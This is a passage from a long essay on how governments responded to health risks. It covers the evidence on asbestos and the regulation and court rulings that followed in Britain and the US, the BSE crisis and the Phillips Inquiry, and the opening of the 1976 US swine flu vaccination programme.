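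Mesothelioma was much easier to attribute to asbestos because it is normally rare. In South Africa, a local doctor named Sleggs noticed an unusual number of cases around the asbestos mines and sent samples to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. The two men toured the area, asking families and colleagues about each patient's past. Of 47 patients, 45 had encountered asbestos, some of them only as children playing on waste dumps. The findings, which Wagner and his colleagues published in 1960, implied that a few months of exposure could be enough to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and most lung cancers seemed to need ten years or more. In London, Muriel Newhouse then traced 76 cases through hospital records. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory.

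The British government made mesothelioma a compensable disease in 1966, according to *Protecting the Workers*, six years after Wagner's paper. Lung cancer became compensable thirty years after Doll's paper. As with diethylstilboestrol and vinyl chloride, the rarer cancer led to a faster response, but compensation did not reduce exposure.

By 1964 there was also strong evidence of harm to the workers whom the 1931 rules had left out. Selikoff (1964), an American physician, pointed to British official records of 365 people who died with asbestosis between 1924 and 1955, 65 of whom also had cancer of the lung or its lining. Some researchers still doubted that such figures proved an increased risk. For his own study, Selikoff used trade union lists because a manufacturer had refused him access to its records. He examined 392 insulation workers and others with at least twenty years' exposure,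 and found asbestosis in 339 of them. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. Julian Peto, a British cancer researcher, later called the earlier focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

British rules in 1969 limited factory air to two asbestos fibres per millilitre. The limit did not account for cancer, and Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level.

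### A television film and the ban

Journalists kept asbestos in the news from the mid-1960s. Television programmes in 1971 and 1975 described conditions at Acre Mill, a Yorkshire factory owned by the Cape company, and a local MP complained that inspectors had not enforced the 1931 rules there. The parliamentary ombudsman agreed, and in 1976 the government appointed the Simpson Committee. In 1979 the committee recommended banning blue asbestos and sprayed insulation, licensing the contractors who removed asbestos, and halving the limit for white asbestos to one fibre per millilitre. The bans would have cost the industry little, because companies had already withdrawn blue asbestos and mostly stopped spraying.

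The government had still not carried out the Simpson recommendations in 1982, when Yorkshire Television broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life*. The two-hour documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was 47 and had mesothelioma after working at Acre Mill for a few months. In response, the government carried out the recommendations. In 1984 it introduced licensing and cut the limits further, to 0.5 fibres per millilitre for white asbestos and 0.2 for brown.

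Doll criticised the film as unscientific and emotional. It gave specialists no new evidence about mesothelioma, which they had linked to brief exposure more than twenty years earlier. But it influenced ministers as the studies had not, perhaps because viewers could watch one identifiable person dying from a job she had held for only months. It also came at a convenient time for the government, which already had a list of measures from its own committee. If a similar film had appeared in 1965, the government would have had no such list to act on.

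Ministers adopted a full ban in 1998, and it took effect the following year. Gee and Greenberg identify no new discovery that led to it. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded by 1986 that all three types of asbestos caused cancer and that no safe level was known. But the market had since shrunk. Imports into the European Union fell from more than 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993, so a ban affected far less trade. France had also banned asbestos in 1997, and an EU-wide ban followed. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and lost. The WTO's appeal body ruled in 2001 that a government may base health policy on qualified scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree.

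Substitutes for most uses of asbestos were available by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s, so substitutes alone do not explain the timing. Asbestos was cheap because its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused, and its producers formed cartels that slowed the spread of alternatives. Asbestos companies also had less to gain from a change than CFC makers, who could expect to sell the replacements for their own product.

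### Why the evidence always lagged

Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a person first breathes asbestos, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. A study of recent recruits will therefore find little wrong with them, even if their work is very dangerous. During the Second World War, researchers examined workers in four American naval shipyards and found three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes. All three had worked in dust above the recommended level, so the researchers concluded that the job was safe below it. As *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out, most of the workers had been exposed for less than five years, too short a time for the disease to show.

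Studies missed workers who had left. Merewether and Price, for example, examined only current workers, so they probably underestimated the disease. If 40 of 100 workers fall ill and 30 of those leave, a survey of the remaining 70 will find 10 sick people, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%. Deane had warned in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old hands who seem to thrive on it. In 1952 Turner's company doctor, J. F. Knox, still took reassurance from the vigorous men over 70 who worked in Canada's asbestos mines.

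The third difficulty was that conditions kept changing. Murray suggested in 1906 that the dust was already under better control, and people repeated the argument for most of the century. In 1964 Knox and his colleagues reported on Doll's group of workers and thought improved conditions might have removed the danger completely. They could not yet have known, because lung cancers caused by the dust levels of 1931 would not have been apparent until the 1950s, and most of the mesotheliomas not until about 1970, just after the government had replaced the 1931 rules. A typical mesothelioma from a first exposure in 1969 would appear in about 2009, ten years after the ban.

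It was reasonable to expect less dust to cause less disease. But a government that insisted on observed harm at current dust levels could get that evidence only after those levels were no longer current. The alternative was to extrapolate from workers with heavier exposure, as American regulators had tried to do before the benzene ruling.

A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have spared about 34,000 of the country's expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace was campaigning on the issue, but the estimate of total victims came from the Dutch government.

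### How an American court rejected a ban

EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering restrictions on asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the record behind the final rule, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), was over 45,000 pages long. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996. EPA expected it to cost $450–800 million and to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting.

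The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* in October 1991. Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos causes asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma, and left it to EPA to decide whether all types of fibre were similarly dangerous. He objected to how the agency had justified a ban.

The court's main objection to EPA's asbestos ban was that the agency had not properly considered anything milder. At the time, TSCA required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and a ban was the most burdensome. EPA had compared a ban with no further action, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or tighter workplace limits would save. The agency doubted that such limits would be well enforced. Judge Smith replied that regulators must assume a reasonable effort at enforcement. EPA had good reason for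 its doubt, since Britain had brought only two prosecutions under its asbestos regulations in 37 years.

Smith also faulted EPA for refusing to assess the substitutes. Pipe makers would probably switch to PVC or ductile iron, and making either carried cancer risks that EPA admitted might be similar to those of asbestos pipe. Engineers commissioned by EPA could not say whether replacement brakes would be safe on cars designed for asbestos ones, and one expected extra deaths from skidding to exceed the lives saved. EPA further damaged its case by adding exposure estimates after the hearings closed. These raised the predicted number of lives saved from 120 to 168, and opponents had no chance to question them.

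Latency, which had hidden the harm from British researchers, also counted against the ban in court. EPA had counted only thirteen years of benefits and described everything after 2000 as "unquantified benefits". Smith would not let the agency use these to justify very high costs. He also objected that EPA had discounted each life from the date of exposure instead of the date of injury. Under his approach, at the agency's discount rate of 3%, a death prevented 40 years after exposure counts as 1/1.03⁴⁰, or about 0.31 of a death.

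### What the agency was willing to pay

Smith's last complaint was about cost. The economists George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper later analyzed EPA's figures for 31 products, and *When is a Life Too Costly to Save* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) gives the cost per cancer case avoided. The table shows some of their results alongside the court's.

| Banned product | Lives saved, in the court's opinion | Cost per life saved, in the court's opinion | Cost per cancer case avoided, Van Houtven and Cropper |
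|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | $43–76 million | $45 million |
| Cement shingles | 0.32 | $72–106 million | $77 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $14–54 million | $40 million (roof); $6 million (other) |
| Gaskets | 32 | $6–8 million | $17 million (beater-add); $43 million (sheet) |

The gasket figures probably differ because the court's include the late exposure estimates. Without those estimates, the number of lives saved falls from 32 to about 7. Smith wrote in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans in thirteen years, over twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The comparison was unfair to the ban because the figure for lives saved left out most of the later benefits.

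The rule's cost per cancer avoided varied widely by product. Van Houtven and Cropper's figures for the 21 banned products with complete data add up to a cost of about $530 million and 201 cancers avoided, or $2.6 million per cancer. Replacement linings for drum brakes accounted for 136 of those cancers but only $14 million of the cost. Banning only the twelve products for which a ban cost less than $5 million per cancer avoided would have prevented 92% of the cancers for 8% of the cost. This narrower ban would have addressed the complaint about cost, but not the one about the safety of replacement brakes.

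Van Houtven and Cropper also estimated how much EPA was willing to make others pay. In their model, EPA tends to ban a product when

aM + bC > 0,

where M is the number of cancer cases avoided, C is the cost in millions of dollars, and b is negative. The agency is evenly balanced when C/M = −a/b. Fitting the model to EPA's decisions gave a = 4.85 and b = −0.099, which implies that it would accept a cost of about $49 million per case. The margin of error runs from $37 million to $61 million, and few products lay close to the dividing line. EPA banned pipe at $45 million per case but exempted asbestos packing at $43 million.

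Studies of the extra pay that workers require for dangerous jobs suggest a value of about $5 million per life, a tenth of EPA's. The comparison is imperfect because workers may not know they are breathing asbestos and so cannot demand extra pay for it. Smith wrote that regulators rarely, if ever, justified a safety regulation with costs as high as those in the asbestos rule. But the two economists, in a summary for Resources for the Future, estimated that EPA's pesticide decisions implied a figure of $52 million for each cancer avoided among the people who apply pesticides. For toxic air pollutants before 1987, the figure was only $15 million, even though the law required EPA to ignore the costs of regulating those pollutants and to weigh the costs of regulating asbestos and pesticides.

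The court let EPA keep its bans on new uses of asbestos and on products that manufacturers had already stopped making by July 1989, when the rule came out, and these bans cost hardly anything.

### The second American ban

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA to remove the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, although the agency must still consider cost when it chooses a remedy. In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile. The rule covers gaskets, replacement brakes, oilfield brake blocks and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, with phase-out periods of months to years (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

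In 1989 EPA exempted the asbestos diaphragms used to make chlorine from its ban. Van Houtven and Cropper estimated that banning them would have cost $2.3 billion and prevented about a fifth of one cancer case, which explains the exemption. Their estimate is a poor guide to the cost in 2024, because 35 years had given the industry time to adopt other methods. Even so, EPA banned the diaphragms in 2024 more because the law had changed than because of new evidence of danger.

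In June 2025, the Trump administration said it would delay and review the EPA's Biden-era asbestos ban, but it dropped the plan three weeks later (Borst 2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). Meanwhile, chemical industry associations had asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn the parts of the rule that affected them, while a steelworkers' union, firefighters and health groups argued that the rule was too weak. At the hearing on 1 June 2026, the judges asked almost entirely about standing, the requirement that challengers show they have suffered or will suffer a concrete injury (Borst 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*).

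On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* for lack of standing. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that the industry challengers' brief left the court guessing who their members were and how the rule hurt them. The firefighters cited figures showing that their mesothelioma rate was twice the general population's, but Gelman reports that the court found their claim of increased risk too conjectural.

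The ban therefore stands, but the court has not said whether the evidence for it was good enough. The question still matters because in September 2026 the same court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and that the judges rejected EPA's legal and evidentiary reasoning. Engelhardt declined to discuss what that decision means for future cases.

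### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In 1898, from Deane. The first study to measure how common the disease was among British workers came in 1930.
2. **When did the first costly action come?** On paper, in 1931, but weak enforcement kept the cost to factories low. Britain imposed tighter controls in 1984 and adopted a full ban in 1998. The American ban of 1989 mostly failed in court, and its successor dates from 2024.
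3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** Merewether and Price showed that asbestosis became more common with longer exposure, Doll measured the risk of lung cancer, and Wagner linked mesothelioma to brief contact. The controls of 1984 followed a television film, and no comparable discovery came shortly before either full ban.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** EPA put the cost of its 1989 ban at $450–800 million, to be borne by manufacturers and their customers. Workers and their families bore most of the cost of delay, though some of it eventually reached companies and insurers. Turner Brothers arranged in 1994 to pay up to £1 billion in claims.
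5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** Yes, before the first warning. Deane's report cited lung injuries that doctors had already attributed to the work.

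## BSE, or mad cow disease

Britain took a century to ban asbestos, but it began spending heavily on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, within weeks of learning of ten human cases. The public cost rose from £31 million in 1995–96 to £1,548 million in 1996–97, the financial year that began less than two weeks after the cases were announced. The government had taken cheaper precautions in 1988 and 1989, when nobody knew whether BSE could harm people, but enforced them badly.

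The fullest account comes from a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000. Its remit ended on 20 March 1996, the day of the announcement, so it judged the years when the danger to people was only suspected, not the spending that followed.

### Why nobody could say whether people were at risk

In November 1986 government pathologists recognised a new disease, BSE, in the brains of cows that had become nervous and unsteady before they died. The brains were full of tiny holes, as in scrapie, a disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human dementia. Most scientists now think that a misshapen protein, called a prion, causes all three by making normal copies of the same protein misfold. Cooking does not reliably destroy prions, and the body produces no immune response that a blood test could detect. A cow could carry BSE for about five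 years while looking healthy.

By the end of 1987 the epidemiologist John Wilesmith had traced the outbreak to meat and bone meal, a protein feed that renderers made from animal carcasses. Cattle were eating the remains of other cattle, so one infected animal could pass the disease to many more.

Wilesmith's work explained how cattle caught BSE but left open whether people could catch it. Prion diseases cross between some species and not others, and a strain that has passed through a new host may infect animals that the original strain could not. Scientists could inject mice or monkeys with infected brain tissue, but the experiments took years and gave only indirect evidence about people who ate beef. The absence of human cases was not reassuring, because kuru, a prion disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives, could take decades to appear. Officials therefore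 faced what the European Environment Agency calls uncertainty rather than risk.

### Three measures taken on suspicion

The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. The main aim was to protect cattle, and the cost was modest because renderers could still sell the meal as feed for pigs and poultry. In August the government began slaughtering visibly sick cattle and destroying their carcasses. Until then, farmers could legally sell such animals for food. At first the government paid only half the value of an animal found to have BSE, which gave farmers a reason to sell a cow that might be infected before anyone examined it. The government raised the payment to the full value in 1990.

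The third measure, which took effect in England and Wales in November 1989, kept the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle out of human food. It was the only one of the three that protected people from cattle that were infected but not yet ill. Most of these tissues were worth little, so the meat trade lost far less than it would have from any restriction on beef itself.

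All of this cost little by later standards. According to Lord Whitty's figures in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*HL Deb 27 January 2004 vol 656 c38WA*, 2004), the public cost of BSE was £139 million for the three financial years before the 1996 crisis, including research and administration.

### What the Southwood working party concluded

In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party of four on the disease. None of them specialised in spongiform brain diseases. In their report, published in February 1989, they reasoned mainly by analogy with scrapie, which they thought was the probable source of BSE. Scrapie had been present in British sheep for over 200 years, and nobody had found that it infected people. They concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that if they were wrong the implications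 would be "extremely serious".

The estimate was reasonable given the thin evidence, and the warning attached to it was just as important. Its weak point was the link with scrapie. If BSE had another origin, or had changed in cattle, people's long experience of eating sheep was a poor guide to the risk from beef. The Phillips Inquiry later concluded that BSE probably came from a new source in the 1970s, possibly a genetic mutation in a single animal, rather than from scrapie.

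The working party's recommendations were also inconsistent with its reasoning. It advised baby food makers not to use certain cattle offal, but didn't recommend the same protection for anyone else. The Phillips Inquiry criticised the report for not explaining why visibly sick animals should be kept out of food but the most infectious tissues of animals about to fall sick should not. The government's offal ban therefore went further than its scientific advisers had recommended.

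### How a hedged estimate became a reassurance

Ministers kept repeating the reassuring half of Southwood's conclusion but gradually stopped mentioning its warning. A ministerial answer in March 1989, in Hansard's *HC Deb 10 March 1989 vol 148 cc88-93W* (1989), kept the warning but softened "extremely serious" to "serious". Less than a month later, the MP Ron Davies asked whether the ministry had assessed the danger from cattle that were still incubating BSE. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 04 April 1989 vol 150 c52W* (1989), the junior minister Donald Thompson replied only that Southwood thought any implications for human health most unlikely. That did not answer the question, since the slaughter policy removed only animals with symptoms. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 June 1989 vol 154 c350W* (1989) records that MacGregor, on the day he announced the offal ban, again called the risk "remote" and spoke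 of "extreme prudence".

In May 1990 vets reported a similar brain disease in a pet cat, a species not known to catch scrapie. This suggested that BSE could infect animals that scrapie did not, which weakened the analogy Southwood had relied on. The government responded by insisting more firmly that beef was safe. MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. The Phillips Inquiry found that people went on citing Southwood's provisional opinion for years as if it were established science.

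The inquiry found that ministers and officials had not lied and had sincerely believed the risk was remote. It also found that they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they failed to tell the public, or the people enforcing the rules, that a risk to human life was possible.

### What poor enforcement cost

The silence mattered because meat inspectors and slaughtermen had to carry out the precautions. Many had heard repeatedly that BSE was no danger to people, so they had little reason to be careful about removing every piece of spinal cord. When government vets visited slaughterhouses unannounced in 1995, they found carcasses that had passed inspection with pieces of cord still attached. Some processors also used machines to strip the remaining meat from cattle backbones, and the product could include nerve tissue. The government did not ban this use of backbones until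 December 1995, six years after the offal ban.

The feed ban had similar gaps. Officials gave the trade about five weeks to clear its stocks, and some merchants and farmers went on using old feed after the deadline. Mills that made cattle feed on the same equipment as pig and poultry feed contaminated the cattle feed with traces of the other. The ministry had assumed that such traces were harmless, but experiments later showed that a cow could catch BSE from a piece of infected tissue the size of a peppercorn. The ban eventually reversed the epidemic, but more than 40,000 cattle born after it took effect developed the disease.

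The inquiry's overall judgement was fairly mild. It called the measures sensible, though not always timely or properly enforced, and said that most of those responsible emerged with credit. Southwood was harsher in *'Too secret...too late'*, accusing the agriculture ministry of optimism, secrecy and a "soft" line with industry. The inquiry, which had access to the ministry's files, found no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. But weak enforcement could still have favoured the industry, even if officials didn't intend it to.

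### Why ten cases were enough

The government set up a surveillance unit in Edinburgh in 1990 to look for changes in CJD. The first suspicious cases were hard to interpret. By late 1995 four dairy farmers whose herds had BSE had died of CJD or were suspected of having it, but they turned out to have the ordinary form of the disease. Doctors also reported CJD in two British teenagers that autumn. In December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told a television interviewer that there was no conceivable risk from the beef then on sale.

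On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that the unit had found ten cases of a new form of the disease, now called variant CJD. The government's expert committee on spongiform diseases had concluded that exposure to BSE before the offal ban was the "most likely explanation". According to Lean's *Deadly peril in our culture of denial*, officials had been due to write to schools that day, recommending that they put beef back on the menu.

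The ten cases were significant only because they differed from ordinary CJD, which kills about one person in a million each year. Ordinary CJD mostly strikes people in their sixties, but these patients had fallen ill between the ages of 16 and 39. Their brains contained large protein deposits ringed by holes, a pattern that pathologists had not seen in earlier British cases. They also lived longer after their first symptoms than patients with ordinary CJD.

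The unit then looked for other causes. It found no sign that the patients had caught the disease through medical treatment, and the genetic tests it ran showed none of the known mutations that cause inherited CJD. Better detection was also an unlikely explanation, because other European countries were running similar surveillance and had not reported the same pattern. Britain, however, had an enormous epidemic of BSE, a related disease, in its cattle, and most of its people ate beef.

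The cases were too unusual to attribute to chance, but they did not prove that BSE was the cause. The committee's wording implied that a link was more likely than not, roughly the standard of proof in a civil court. Experiments in 1996 and 1997 provided stronger evidence, showing that the agents of BSE and variant CJD had the same molecular signature and behaved the same way in mice.

The government last refused to restrict beef only three months before it decided to act, so the amount of evidence it required is easier to identify than in most cases. It refused when two teenagers had what appeared to be a familiar disease, and acted when ten young patients had a new one.

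### What followed, and what it cost

The expert committee recommended that licensed plants remove the bones from cattle over 30 months old, since BSE rarely appeared in younger animals. It did not ask for a ban on beef. But shoppers stopped buying beef, and on 27 March the European Commission banned British beef exports worldwide. Supermarkets and farmers' leaders wanted a simpler rule that customers would trust. Within two weeks of Dorrell's statement, the government had banned the use of any meat from cattle over 30 months old in human food. It then promised to buy and destroy the animals.

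In June 1996 the government expected to spend £2,470 million over three years, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 June 1996 vol 280 cc235-6W* (1996). Lord Whitty's later figures give £3,120 million for the same years, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same items. By 2002–03 total spending since the crisis had reached about £4.8 billion. The over-thirty-months scheme accounted for about half of planned spending to 1999–2000, according to a breakdown in Hansard. A selective cull of cattle thought most likely to develop BSE accounted for another £180 million. The government agreed to the cull largely to get the export ban lifted.

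European taxpayers shared the cost, and Britain received about £1.8 billion from the European budget over the ten years to 2002–03. The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report concerning the Community financing of certain measures* (1998) shows that the crisis was expensive elsewhere too. Only about a quarter of the ECU 2,149 million that the European Union made available for 1996 and 1997 went to Britain's two slaughter schemes (the ECU preceded the euro). The rest went to all member states, roughly in proportion to herd size.

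Much of this £4.8 billion supported farmers and the beef market, so the full sum overstates the cost of protecting people from infection. Tasker (1998), in *BSE crisis cost £1bn in first year*, reports a government estimate that demand for British beef and beef products fell by 36% in the year after the announcement. Subsidies reduced the loss in beef sales from £806 million to £81 million, and predictions of up to 46,000 lost jobs did not come true. The net loss to the economy was still between £740 million and £980 million.

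### From 75 deaths to 136,000

In 1996, nobody knew whether the ten patients were most of the victims or the first of a great many. The eventual death toll would be about 200 if they were 5% of the total, but 100,000 if they were one in ten thousand. The total depended mainly on how long the disease took to appear in people and how many people had caught it from food, and ten cases provided almost no evidence about either.

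In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues predicted between 75 and 80,000 human cases of variant CJD. Three years later, with several times as many cases to work from, Azra Ghani and colleagues still found that any total from 63 to 136,000 was consistent with the data. The forecasts narrowed only after deaths peaked at 28 in 2000. In 2003 Ghani's group predicted about 40 more deaths, with an upper bound of 540.

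The surveillance unit has counted 178 deaths in Britain, the last in 2016. The total could still rise, because tests on stored appendixes suggest that about one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein, and nobody knows whether any of these people will fall ill. But the toll so far is close to the bottom of the early forecast ranges, which reflected real uncertainty but gave ministers little help in deciding how much to spend.

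### Too late, and then too much

Geoffrey Lean, writing in the *Independent* days after the announcement, accused the authorities of acknowledging danger only "when confronted with corpses", as they had with asbestos. He argued that the costs of precautions are immediate and fall on a vocal industry, while the benefits of preventing an epidemic are hard to prove and spread across the population. Lean's charge is fair for restrictions on beef but not for the offal ban, which the government adopted more than six years before anyone linked a human death to BSE. He also blamed the Thatcher government for scrapping planned controls on animal feed. The Phillips Inquiry rejected the related theory that changes in rendering had caused the epidemic, because no rendering method had ever fully destroyed the agent.

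It is unclear how many lives earlier action would have saved. Southwood doubted that anyone could ever be certain whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused even one death, since many victims may have eaten infected meat before then. Faster action in 1987 and 1988 might have helped more, because sick animals were still entering the food supply and the ministry had restricted what its vets could tell others about the disease.

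The evidence of overspending is strongest for the later years of the over-thirty-months rule. The Food Standards Agency, created in 2000, compared the rule with the system used elsewhere in Europe, which allowed older cattle into food if they tested negative for BSE (*The review of the OTM rule*, 2005). Modellers at Imperial College estimated how much infected tissue each option would let into food and how many human cases would follow. The agency's advisory group, which included farmers and consumer representatives, found little difference between the options. The rule was costing £300–400 million a year, and the cost per death prevented was "far in excess" of the highest figure the government used in other policies.

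The agency's account gives no figure for that cost. As a rough calculation, if the government were willing to pay £2 million to prevent a death, a rule costing £300 million a year would have to prevent 150 deaths a year, more than five times the number who died in the worst year of the epidemic. FoodNavigator's *End to OTM rule?* (2003) reports that removing the high-risk tissues already took out over 99% of any infectivity in an animal, so the rule had little left to prevent.

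The agency told ministers in July 2003 that testing could replace the rule. A survey of human tissue then suggested that more people might be infected than the modellers had assumed. The modellers revised their figures, and the agency gave the same advice a year later. Ministers kept the rule until November 2005, when the new testing system was ready. By the agency's figures, the delay of more than two years cost at least £600 million, less what testing would have cost.

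The case against the original decision in 1996 is weaker. If preventing a death was worth £2 million, the full £4.8 billion was justified only if it prevented about 2,400 deaths. The spending could not help people who had already eaten infected meat, so the forecast of 80,000 cases did not by itself justify it. But inspectors had found spinal cord on carcasses only months earlier, so ministers could not assume that the offal ban was removing 99% of the danger. If BSE had been as deadly as the highest forecasts implied, even a small amount of new exposure might have killed thousands.

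Some of the money was wasted, regardless of how dangerous BSE was. Farmers Weekly's *What the papers say BSE cost* (1998) summarises an audit which found that the ministry first paid £87.50 to dispose of each carcass, then an average of £25 once companies had to compete for the work, a difference of £62.5 million for every million cattle. The auditors partly excused the early prices, and the ministry was in a poor position to bargain because it had to destroy so many animals at short notice.

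The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different measures. Strictly enforcing the offal ban from 1989 would have cost far less than destroying millions of older cattle, and would have protected people more, since far more infected animals were then entering the food supply. Ministers in 1996 would also have had better grounds for choosing the committee's milder advice, though perhaps not enough to satisfy shoppers or the European Commission.

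### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In November 1986 for cattle. For people, the clearest early warning was the Southwood report of February 1989, which judged harm most unlikely but potentially extremely serious.
2. **When did the first costly action come?** In late March 1996, with the export ban and the removal of cattle over 30 months old from food. The measures of 1988 and 1989 were cheap by comparison.
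3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** The disease in cats showed in 1990 that the analogy with scrapie was unsafe, but it did not lead to restrictions on beef. The ten cases of variant CJD did.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** About £4.8 billion in public money from 1996–97 to 2002–03, of which the European budget repaid more than a third. Farmers and the meat trade bore further losses.
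5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** In cattle, from the start. In people, nobody had attributed a death to BSE before March 1996, and the costly measures followed within days.

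## Pandemic preparedness

In 1996, the British government paid for costly measures against BSE after ten people had fallen ill. In 1976, the US government decided to vaccinate its whole population against a strain of influenza that had killed one soldier, but the pandemic it feared never came. In 2005, the US government prepared for another strain, H5N1 bird flu, which had killed 62 people in Asia in two years. Britain ranked pandemic influenza among its most serious risks and rehearsed for it, but had not finished much of the work the rehearsals called for when COVID-19 arrived.

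Flu viruses usually change only a little each year, so most healthy adults keep some immunity. A few times a century, a virus changes so much that hardly anyone is immune, and it can spread around the world within three to six months. *Pandemic Influenza*, a briefing for the US Congress (Lister 2005), puts American deaths at 500,000 or more in the 1918 pandemic, about 70,000 in 1957 and about 34,000 in 1968. Officials could therefore be nearly certain of another pandemic without knowing when it would come or how many people it would kill.

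### One death at Fort Dix

In February 1976 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One of them had died after refusing to go to hospital and joining an overnight hike. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who took office in 1977, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

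CDC had good reasons to worry. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had antibodies to it. It was passing between people. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, although David Sencer, CDC's director at the time, later put the number at more than 200. Many specialists also believed that pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, which made another due by about 1979. The evidence for these cycles was thin, since scientists had studied only a handful of pandemics.

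Other evidence was reassuring. An ordinary flu strain soon crowded out the new one at Fort Dix. Investigators looked for swine flu in the surrounding towns, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other cases of it spreading between people. By early March they knew of thirteen sick men, including the one who died. But no laboratory test could show how deadly the virus would be if it spread.

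### How "possible" became "will"

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met to advise CDC. Most members later recalled that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they gave no figures at the meeting. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

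Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months. He wrote that the government had to decide within two weeks. Manufacturers did need a decision by then, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise them. The decision to vaccinate people could wait, since vaccinations could not start for months, but Sencer presented the two as one decision.

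On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official how probable a pandemic was and was told "unknown". Mathews later explained that this had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had seemed too small to act on. The same morning, he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans". He seems to have reached that figure by doubling the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

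Mathews's note merged two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be one in 2,500. Even at 20% each, it would be only 4%. Most of the experts did not expect a repeat of 1918, partly because antibiotics could by then treat the pneumonia that had killed many of its victims.

On 24 March, President Gerald Ford gathered leading scientists at the White House to find out whether anyone disagreed. He asked for a show of hands, then offered to meet privately with anyone who had doubts. Nobody came forward, though one participant later regretted his silence. Alexander had not been invited. One of Ford's aides described Sencer's memorandum as "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president rejected it. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and within a month Congress had given him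 the $135 million he asked for.

Neustadt and Fineberg found no party-political motive. They blamed overconfident specialists and several officials who each had a reason to welcome the programme, such as a wish to show the value of preventive medicine. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, dispute part of this account, writing that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. But Sencer's memorandum, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprinted, mentioned the 450,000 American deaths of 1918–19 in the second item on its list of facts.

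### Forty million vaccinations

The programme nearly stopped before it began, because insurers would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers against injury claims. Congress was slow to help until early August, when a mysterious illness killed men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Many people feared that it was swine flu. Laboratory tests had ruled out influenza by 4 August, but Congress still passed a law on liability within about a week, and Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that it would have done so without the scare.

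Vaccination started on 1 October. By 16 December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. During that time doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient who had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after vaccination. More reports followed, and Ford agreed to suspend the programme. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) identified 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of the 532 would have developed the syndrome anyway. The study estimated just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all. Lister puts the number of deaths at 32.

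### Whether the decision was wrong

Sencer, who lost his job over the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, continued to defend it. He and Millar argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and they put the direct cost at less than $500 million in 2005 prices.

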